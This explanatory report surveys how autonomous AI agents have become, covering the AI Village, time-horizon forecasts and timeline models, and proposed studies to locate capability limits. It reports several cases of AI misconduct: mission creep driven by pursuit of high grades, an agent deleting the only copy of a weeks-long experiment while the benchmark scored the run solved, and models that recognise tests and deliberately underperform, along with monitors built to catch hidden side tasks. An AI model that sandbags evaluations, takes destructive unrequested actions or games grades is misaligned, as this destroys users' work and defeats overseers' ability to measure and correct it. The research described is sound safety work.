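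Ordinary users see a milder version. Zvi writes that "mission creep" is common with GPT-6.2 Astra and attributes it to the model's pursuit of high grades. If he is right, the way developers train an agent can make it drift from its assigned goal even when it has no other goal.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public project of the research group AI Digest. Each agent has a computer, internet access and an account for email and documents, and all the agents share a group chat (Tekofsky, 2026, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). The project began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

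The organisers usually set the goal. With people helping in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the organisers closed the chat to the public, the agents earned $200 by selling merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed. Tekofsky also reports that the agents of late 2025 stayed on task much better than those of the spring, which invented contact lists and gave up. Better models didn't always bring better results, though. A May 2026 post on the AI Village blog is titled "More capable AI, less money raised" and adds that having human donors helps.

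Even an assigned goal can leave an agent a lot of choice. AgentWiki describes how organisers instructed an agent to do kind things, and the agent chose to send an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer.

The organisers told the agents to choose their own goals at least three times. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers a week in October when the agents made generative art, news digests and bots that used NASA material. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) records that they chose again in December and, by the end of the week, had built dashboards and a set of rules for managing their memories. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes how they then turned the Village's 325-day history into an interactive timeline, adding 211 events in two days.

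These choices don't reveal much about the agents' preferences either. The organisers' message told the agents to pick a goal and pursue it, so they were following instructions when they started a project. By February they had months of notes about the Village, which made its history an obvious subject, and agents in a shared chat can easily adopt one another's ideas. A few days of work also can't show whether an agent would stick with a goal for months.

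Success was harder to judge than in the weeks with assigned goals, because nobody had said what the agents should achieve. A Claude model wrote AI Digest's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors, so the timeline's reported 100% accuracy on dates should be treated with some caution. Some failures are clearer, such as several uploads in February that silently failed while the agents believed they had succeeded.

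The agents also kept blaming the platform for their own clumsy clicking. In December, they began their free week by writing elaborate documentation of computer bugs that mostly didn't exist. An agent with an assigned task might have lost some time to the same false belief, but these agents were free to make it their goal. They moved on only after one of the Village's creators gently corrected them.

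## Forecasts of how autonomous AI systems will become

Forecasters estimate what agents will be able to do in 2028 or 2035 by extending a measured trend, modeling the causes of progress, or asking experts. In 2026 some forecasters thought AI could well automate all office work before 2028, while a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for something similar.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons near a working week in November 2026, so 40 hours is a reasonable starting point. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.6 times to reach it. At the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, METR's estimate for the whole period since GPT-2, it would happen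 in early 2030.

Forecasts based on agents' performance in real work give later dates. Naam estimates from OpenAI's usage records that agents there succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. That length would have to double 7.2 times to reach 40 hours, which would happen in early 2029 at the fast rate and early 2031 at the slow one. So it may be more than two years before agents can dependably do real research tasks as long as the ones they now complete half the time on METR's tests.

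Forecast dates are earlier for some other tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon at about 20 times METR's figure for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. If that ratio also holds for METR's newer tasks, the horizon on easily verified software tasks is already 800 hours.

| Starting measure | Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
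|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-verify software tasks, 50% success | 800 hours | 1.3 | April 2027 | August 2027 |
| METR's new tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 5.6 | July 2028 | early 2030 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 12.9 | September 2030 | mid-2034 |

At the fast rate, the choice of starting measure moves the date by more than three years, while changing the rate in the middle row moves it by only 19 months. Two people who agree about every measurement can therefore disagree by years about when an agent will do "a year's work" if they have different work in mind.

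The last row may also start from too short a horizon. Redwood Research thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If that ratio also holds at 80% success, where METR's tests suggest a horizon of about 4 hours, agents can reliably do company tasks of about an hour and a half. The dates in the last row would then be 2.6 doublings earlier, or about nine months at the fast rate.

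None of these calculations includes a limit on task length. A straight line on a logarithmic chart eventually passes through every task length, so the fast trend from 40 hours reaches a 50-year career of work in April 2030 and 5,000 years of work in 2032. Extrapolation couldn't reveal an obstacle that would stop agents at 500 hours.

It is also unclear whether a year-long task is much harder than a month-long one, a question that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Several programmers can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project, and they should nearly always divide a years-long one. Most very long projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing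 the individual tasks.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But two months of work is about 330 hours, which the fast trend reaches in autumn 2027. If the ability to divide projects is what matters, the relevant milestone is about 330 hours rather than 2,000.

### Modelling the causes

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group's forecasting model represents a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the AI research and so produce better systems sooner. The forecasters choose a range for each uncertain quantity and run the model many times to produce a spread of dates.

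The model predicts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early versions, the forecasters also had to decide what time horizon such a system would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, first required an 80% time horizon of three years. In April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

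Reaching a horizon a third as long takes 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo assumed. He also shortened that doubling time from 5.5 months, and the group added newer models to its data. Together, these changes moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A good part of the shift therefore came from a judgment about how much ability is enough, which cannot be derived from the trend in horizons.

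By August the group had lost confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear what horizon the Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the uplift is u, they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of five months for u − 1, and an uplift of 20x at the milestone. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

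This approach avoids the question of what horizon is required, but it needs a figure for present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which is probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2x gives a forecast of May 2029, and 4x gives September 2027.

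The full model also includes the feedback from automation, and each forecaster then adjusted its output for whatever they thought it left out. These were their dates for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
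| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart because they chose different inputs and trusted the model's output to different degrees.

### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

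The forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, because research includes more than coding. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was 2030, so his forecast has moved more than two years earlier in three months. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

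They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
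| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so one error could affect them together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI has made progress only about 1.24 times as fast. Outsiders can't check which figure is closer to the truth because of Anthropic's redactions.

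The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, the model may be wrong. Keeping only the matching runs assumes the model's structure is right and only its settings were off. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted dates became later because the model was then extrapolating from slower growth.

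### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026 and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Under the survey's definition of AGI, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in even one would rule it out.

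The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens by then, the experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and that person's unconditional median is later than 2050. The panel's two medians may come from different people, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what the experts think.

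Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, gave earlier dates. In late July they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass tests that include conversation, school mathematics and an old video game. To count as general, it must also assemble a model car, and the institute's definition leaves out physical tasks of this kind.

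These forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one profession, so it could arrive decades before a system that masters them all. But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that systems surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the institute's in most respects, so the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

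The experts answered before METR's November results, so some would probably give earlier dates now. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But members of a broad panel are less likely to change their forecasts together than members of a small community who read the same evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among AI safety researchers, most still think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away.

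### Slowing down or speeding up

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, mainly because of the cost of reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers can no longer afford increases of that size. They can still let models work for longer on each task, but that makes every use more expensive. Whitfill and colleagues also give reason to expect a slowdown, since they calculated that slower growth in compute would delay long horizons by years.

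Naam's best argument concerns the rate of progress on real work. He accepts that exponential growth can close a large gap quickly, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, but only if agents improve as fast at work as they do on benchmarks. OpenAI's March and October figures, taken at face value, suggest that its 80% horizon doubles every 19 months. At that rate, agents there won't dependably finish 40-hour tasks until 2038. If a fifth of the requests were impossible to fulfil, the same data suggest a 44-minute horizon that doubles every six months, which moves the date to late 2029. Better data on failed requests would therefore narrow this forecast more than another benchmark result would.

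Marcus points out that nobody has published horizons at 95% or 99% success, so there is no trend at those levels to extend. He also notes that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years. In May he added that Claude Mythos Preview was not far above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His point about reliability still stands, but his point about the index is weaker now that METR has found Anthropic's version of it rising almost twice as fast as before.

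The best argument for acceleration is that AI now seems to contribute to its own improvement. Earlier booms in computing relied on human researchers, whose number grows slowly, but a company can run more copies of a good model as soon as it has the chips. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, though it was not confident, and the slowdown some people predicted in its time horizons hasn't clearly appeared.

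A small change in each doubling time shows what the two sides disagree about. The table starts from 40 hours in November 2026, with 3.6 months for the first doubling:

| Each doubling takes | One working year (2,000 hours) | One career (100,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| the same time | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | January 2029 | September 2032 |

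The dispute about acceleration shifts the forecast date of the first milestone by only ten months, less than the choice of starting measure does, but it shifts the second by almost four years. It therefore matters much more to someone planning for the 2030s than to someone planning for 2028, who can largely ignore it and focus on which tasks the trend describes.

The accelerating version also reaches an infinite horizon in November 2029, because the shrinking doubling times add up to only 36 months. No agent can do infinitely long work in practice, so either the formula would have to fail before then or time horizons would have to stop being a useful measure. Cotra expects time horizons to stop being useful if agents learn to divide any project into short tasks.

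### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it gave numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by early 2026 the quantities *AI 2027* predicted had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

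The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing both numbers by 0.65 puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and their result depends on how they averaged the predictions. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, raises the February figure from about 65% to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The choice of measure matters even more. Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100, but METR's estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's research is five months ahead of the scenario.

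The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying "around 2030". He then moved his dates earlier in April, August and November. Three moves in the same direction might mean that he was adjusting too slowly, because a forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. But three moves would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

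Others also underestimated progress in 2026. In January Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of being below 40 hours. She extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon at the long-run doubling time, then raised the estimate slightly in case the recent trend was faster. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

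November's result of about 40 hours is at the upper edge of her first forecast and well below her second. METR had changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that she may have overreacted to one impressive model. Her colleagues had also expected less. In an informal poll, about ten METR staff gave an average chance of 29% to a horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2026.

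Forecasts of AI's effect on research were also too low. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Forecasters have therefore underestimated the pace of progress on benchmarks and research uplift in 2026, while *AI 2027* overestimated it for most of the quantities it named, so there is no simple rule for correcting the next forecast.

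Forecasts are useful because they commit people to a date and a definition, and because working through them shows which unknown matters most. For the AI Futures Project, that unknown is how much AI actually speeds up research, and for Naam it is how fast agents improve at ordinary work. Forecasts can't reveal a limit that the measurements have missed, because they add no new observations of what agents can do. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the November forecast will have failed. That would count against the AI Futures Project's model, but the milestone could still arrive in 2029.

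## Studies that could locate the limits

An agent's failure at a task shows only that one system failed with one setup. Failure becomes evidence of a limit when it persists after researchers have changed everything else that might explain it. They would need to try models from several developers and generations, raise the budget a hundredfold or more, and swap the scaffold. They would also need to try seriously to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by training it on similar tasks or giving it hints. Unless the supposed limit also applies to people, a person should have completed the task, because otherwise the task may be broken.

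A rough calculation shows how much this adds. Say a researcher starts out giving a 20% chance to a lasting limit. If an agent with no such limit would fail this test 70% of the time anyway, one failure raises the 20% only to 26%. If agents with no limit would fail in all of ten very different setups only 10% of the time, ten failures raise it to 71%. (Ten independent failures would be rarer, about 3%, but models share training data and methods and tend to fail together.)

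When a model fails at a task, researchers can't prove that they tried hard enough to get it to succeed. A public prize for getting any available model to do the task would help, because an unclaimed prize of a million dollars is better evidence that none can than one laboratory's word. Even then, the failure wouldn't show whether the task is impossible, too expensive or only beyond present systems.

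### Changing one input at a time

A developer could find out what a failure depends on by separately varying training compute, inference compute and algorithms, which usually all change at once in new models. The developer could train models with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, using last year's methods and then this year's, and test each of the six models on the same tasks with three inference budgets. If improving any of the three inputs raises the success rate, the failure is at least partly due to too little compute or inadequate algorithms. If the success rate stays flat across all 18 combinations, the failure may reflect a more lasting limit.

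The training would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4 took, and a large company could easily afford it. The experiment's main weakness is that the models would be small by present standards, and some abilities may appear only in larger ones. Outsiders also can't run it properly, because they don't know the companies' training methods.

Outsiders can, however, vary how much money an agent spends. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% speedup. Six models started from a version people had already optimised, and each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for the agent and its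 experiments.

The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5%, which people would have needed about $3,750 to achieve at their usual rate. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be noise. Researchers running a study like this therefore have to repeat their measurements before reporting a gain or a plateau.

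The human price is very uncertain because METR based it on two interviews and an AI model's estimates. If it is an average over the project's whole history, it also understates what people would have cost at the point where the agents started, because the easy improvements had already been made.

### How many long tasks are enough?

Longer tasks with human baselines would show whether the trend in time horizons continues past a working week, but results from only a few long tasks provide very little evidence. If an agent completes 3 of 5, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 23% to 88% by Wilson's method, a standard approximation, or 15% to 95% by a more cautious exact method. Converting these rates to time horizons with METR's curve gives an even wider range. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds on a fraction p of 32-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 32 × (p/(1 − p))^(1/0.6)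 hours.

| Result on 32-hour tasks | True success rate, 95% interval | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% | 4 to 920 hours |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% | 32 to 120 hours |

The first result is consistent with an agent that can complete half a day's work or one that can complete more than five months' work. Running the same five tasks six times each wouldn't help much, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. If those outcomes correlate at 0.8, thirty runs on five tasks provide about as much information as one run on each of six different tasks.

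Adding more tasks requires collecting more human baselines. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 expert hours and cost $480,000 at $150 an hour, if everyone succeeded. But only the times from successful attempts count, and people finished just over 20% of METR's 12-hour tasks. If a fifth of attempts at the new tasks succeeded and the failures took just as long, getting two successes per task would take 16,000 hours and cost $2.4 million.

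Timing fewer people on more tasks is probably a better way to save money than asking experts to guess the times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used expert guesses for 29% of the tasks in its January set and typically had about four human attempts at each task. ErnestScribbler estimates that people's times differ by a factor of about 2.3, so the average of two people's times is typically off by a factor of 1.8 and the average of four by 1.5. These errors partly cancel across many tasks, whereas timing more people on the same few tasks doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, its intervals for recent models became much narrower.

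Spending more also doesn't answer Witkin's complaint that METR's sample of people is small and biased. Researchers would have to recruit from the whole occupation and time both newcomers and people who already know the project. If a test set takes six months to build while horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading horizon will have roughly tripled by the time the set is ready. Researchers could shorten the delay by using projects that companies already need done, with the agent working on a separate copy.

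### Judgment without knowing the author

Researchers could study judgment by testing whether agents' research proposals are as good as people's. METR staff already score evaluations that models design, and Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcoming the move towards more creative tests. In a fuller study, researchers would mix agents' proposals with people's, rewrite them all in one style and ask experts to rate them without knowing who wrote which. The experts should also guess whether an agent or a person wrote each proposal. If they usually guess right, the rewriting has not hidden the authorship.

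Ninety-three proposals from each side would be enough to distinguish a 50% approval rate from 70%. Rating each proposal twice, at an hour per rating, would take 372 hours and cost about $56,000. That's cheap compared with the long tasks, but the study would measure what experts like, and experts may share mistaken tastes.

Later outcomes don't have that weakness. A funder could carry out a random sample of the proposals, including ones the experts disliked, and see two years later which had worked. Random selection matters because a funder who backs only the favourites never learns whether the experts were wrong about the rest. The funder would have to pay for the research and wait for the results. At the recent pace, time horizons would have grown about a hundredfold by then, and the models in the study would be obsolete. But the funder would know how well the experts' ratings predict success,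 and could use that to interpret quick ratings of newer models.

A faster version uses decisions whose outcomes people already know. For example, Wen and colleagues hid the results of published papers and asked which idea had performed better. The model's training data must end before the outcome became public, and it can be hard to confirm that no results leaked into it.

### Randomising how much freedom agents get

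Unlike usage records, a workplace trial could distinguish what agents can do from what people let them do. It would randomly assign tasks to three levels of supervision: a person approves each action, approves only the plan, or sees only the finished work. Reviewers would then judge each result without knowing its level. If quality stays the same with less supervision, the stricter rules leave some of the agents' ability unused. If quality falls, people's interventions are making up for something the agents lack.

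METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains what went wrong with an earlier kind of trial, in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on programmers' tasks. Some programmers stayed away, and others took part but left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. If AI saves 10% of the time on half of someone's tasks and 60% on the other half, the average saving is 35%. If the person leaves out half of the second group, the trial measures 27%. Many programmers now also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it unclear how long any one task took.

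Varying how much latitude agents get should cause fewer refusals, because everybody keeps their agents. To handle parallel work, a company could give a whole team one level of latitude for a week and measure how much acceptable work it produces per hour of human attention. Distinguishing an 80% acceptance rate from 70% takes about 290 tasks at each level, or more if tasks within a team resemble one another. The company would pay for much of this work anyway, so the main extra costs are the reviews and any damage.

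The trial is also weakest at measuring rare damage. After 300 tasks without a serious accident, the true accident rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free tasks. Companies would sensibly refuse to randomise dangerous work, so the trial couldn't show how much freedom an agent should have in controlling an oil well.

### Shared records and predictions made in advance

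Companies could learn how well agents do ordinary work by recording real tasks in a common format, without running a trial. Each record would need the request, the estimated human time and whose time it was, the agent's permissions, the number of interventions and the reasons for them, the money spent, and how someone decided whether the agent had succeeded. It should also include whether anyone could have fulfilled the request, since impossible requests distort the measured trend.

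OpenAI wants governments to require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research, and hopes companies will adopt shared ways of measuring it. The reports should also include spending. By OpenAI's own figures, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400 at list prices, so some of the improvement in success may come from larger budgets rather than better models.

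The records would be easy to collect once the software existed, but companies would have to agree on what counts as success. OpenAI uses an AI classifier. If such a classifier marked a tenth of failures as successes and a tenth of successes as failures, OpenAI's reported rise from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks would correspond to a true rise from about 4% to 31%. The true rate would have risen about eightfold, rather than less than threefold as reported. Testing every company's classifier on the same few hundred transcripts, already judged by people, would reveal such errors. Shared records would still omit tasks that nobody trusts an agent to try.

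Publishing predictions takes almost no effort and would make all of these studies more informative. Cotra's January forecast gave dates and probabilities, so she could see within weeks that it was too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). People who believe in a limit should make similar predictions, naming a task, a budget, and a success rate that agents will not reach by a given date.

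If a believer in a limit gives a result a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 80%, seeing that result shifts the odds four to one towards the sceptic's view. Three independent results like that would shift them 64 to one, though tests of similar models are rarely independent. A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong, and vague wording makes it easier to explain the failure away. Someone also has to run the test, and METR says it skips some models because its capacity is limited, so a prediction should name a substitute.

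### Finding the first mistake

Success rates show where agents stop succeeding, but not why. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and biological data analysis. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the programming and computer-use runs into 78 types.

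The judges' agreement on the exact type of mistake was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for ten broad families, so only the family labels are reliable enough to be useful. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of mistakes, but only about a third of them were fresh errors, while the rest followed from something that had gone wrong earlier. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were fresh. A developer who counted mistakes and trained the agent to write valid commands might therefore miss the earlier problems that led to most of the faulty actions.

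Programming agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors cause further errors, which would contradict the constant per-step reliability assumed in r^H. But mixing easy and hard runs can create the same pattern. If 12% of runs had errors on a random 40% of their steps and the rest had none, the rates would also be 3% and 40%. That extreme mixture isn't realistic, but a milder one could explain part of the difference.

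The most useful clue concerns feedback. Programming agents failed to notice their first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, apparently because failing tests and error messages revealed the mistakes. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The two groups did different work, and Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between fields directional. Their preprint also still has unfinished passages. A controlled experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a test suite. If the suite restored most of the lost success, the apparent limit would come from a lack of feedback rather than from the agent's ability to do the work.

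Some failures also came from choosing badly among attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to spot mistakes and had it pick the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the same agent's success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. Larger models choosing from the same attempts reached at most 84.3%. However, Scout was trained mostly on command-line tasks, and it added only 2.4 points on programming problems.

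Rahman and colleagues also found harm that a success rate would not show. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. They counted 65 unsafe actions in all. None were necessary for the task and 75% were irreversible, but they don't say how many occurred in solved runs. The count is rough because the two AI judges disagreed more about these cases than about anything else. Even so, a test of whether an agent can work unsupervised ought to check what the agent destroyed, which means inspecting the whole environment and not just the requested file.

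### Models that notice the test

If a model deliberately underperforms, its failures could persist across every budget and scaffold, and researchers using the usual criteria would then mistake its unwillingness for a limit on its ability. METR says that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and can and do behave better as a result, and that capable models may also moderate their performance on other tests.

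METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it isn't sure they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to look for signs that a model has recognised a test, using probes of its internal activity and monitors that read its reasoning. To test monitoring, METR gave agents a second task to pursue alongside an ordinary one and had another model try to catch them doing it. Detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent, so monitors will need to improve along with agents.

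Another check is to train the model briefly on a handful of solved examples. If its score jumps, it probably had most of the ability already. Researchers can also look for scores too low to be explained by chance. A model that knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-choice questions right by guessing, so one that gets only 10 right very probably knows many of the answers.

Comparing tests with real work would also help, since an agent that was holding back only in tests should do better on the job. So far, agents seem to do worse on the job, as Naam finds much shorter horizons inside companies than on benchmarks. The tasks are too different for this to rule out underperformance in tests, but it gives no sign that agents are much more capable than their test results suggest.

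### Scores with no natural unit

Progress can seem to level off because of the scale used to plot it. If a model's benchmark score rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the gains shrink, but the error rate halves each time. A chart of the scores seems to show a ceiling, even though the errors fall in a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

The Epoch Capabilities Index and similar measures use item-response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models succeed at which tasks. The predictions depend only on the differences between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. A score of 150 therefore has no meaning by itself, and neither does a claim that one model is "twice as able" as another. This freedom in setting the scale lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks, but as Nguyen and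 Fithian point out, the result is harder to interpret.

METR expresses ability in human working time, much as the Lexile scale ties reading scores to something outside the test. Working time is easy to understand but is an uneven guide to difficulty. The expenditure horizon uses dollars instead, which gives partial credit for small improvements. However, a fall in chip prices would raise an agent's score without making it more able.

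OpenAI has proposed that developers share their models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi supports the idea but points out that companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data. For example, a model with a perplexity of 8 on a 1,000-token text needs 3,000 bits to encode it. A model that needs the same 3,000 bits but divides the text into 800 tokens has a perplexity of about 13.5, although it predicts the text equally well. Counting bits per character of an agreed text would fix this problem.

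A major limitation of perplexity is that it covers only pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so anyone tracking only this measure would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models. Perplexity is more useful alongside other measures, where it could help separate gains in pretraining from gains that came later.

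### Access to company data

Much of the data these studies need belongs to a few companies. In its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where evidence was withheld, but they can't check that evidence themselves.

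Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Mother Jones observes that companies still decide what access outsiders get, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. An evaluator who can lose access by displeasing the company has a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks them to.

The simplest step would be to publish more data. METR releases the raw data and analysis code for its time horizons, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to reanalyse them. OpenAI published its perplexity figures while acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released records of real work as detailed as OpenAI's.

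If a company has real secrets to protect, outside researchers could first publish their analysis code, then have the company run it on the private records while an auditor checks that the records are complete. The company would share only the agreed totals. It could also release the details after a year, when they would be worth less to competitors, but a government deciding whether to slow a training run would need the information sooner.
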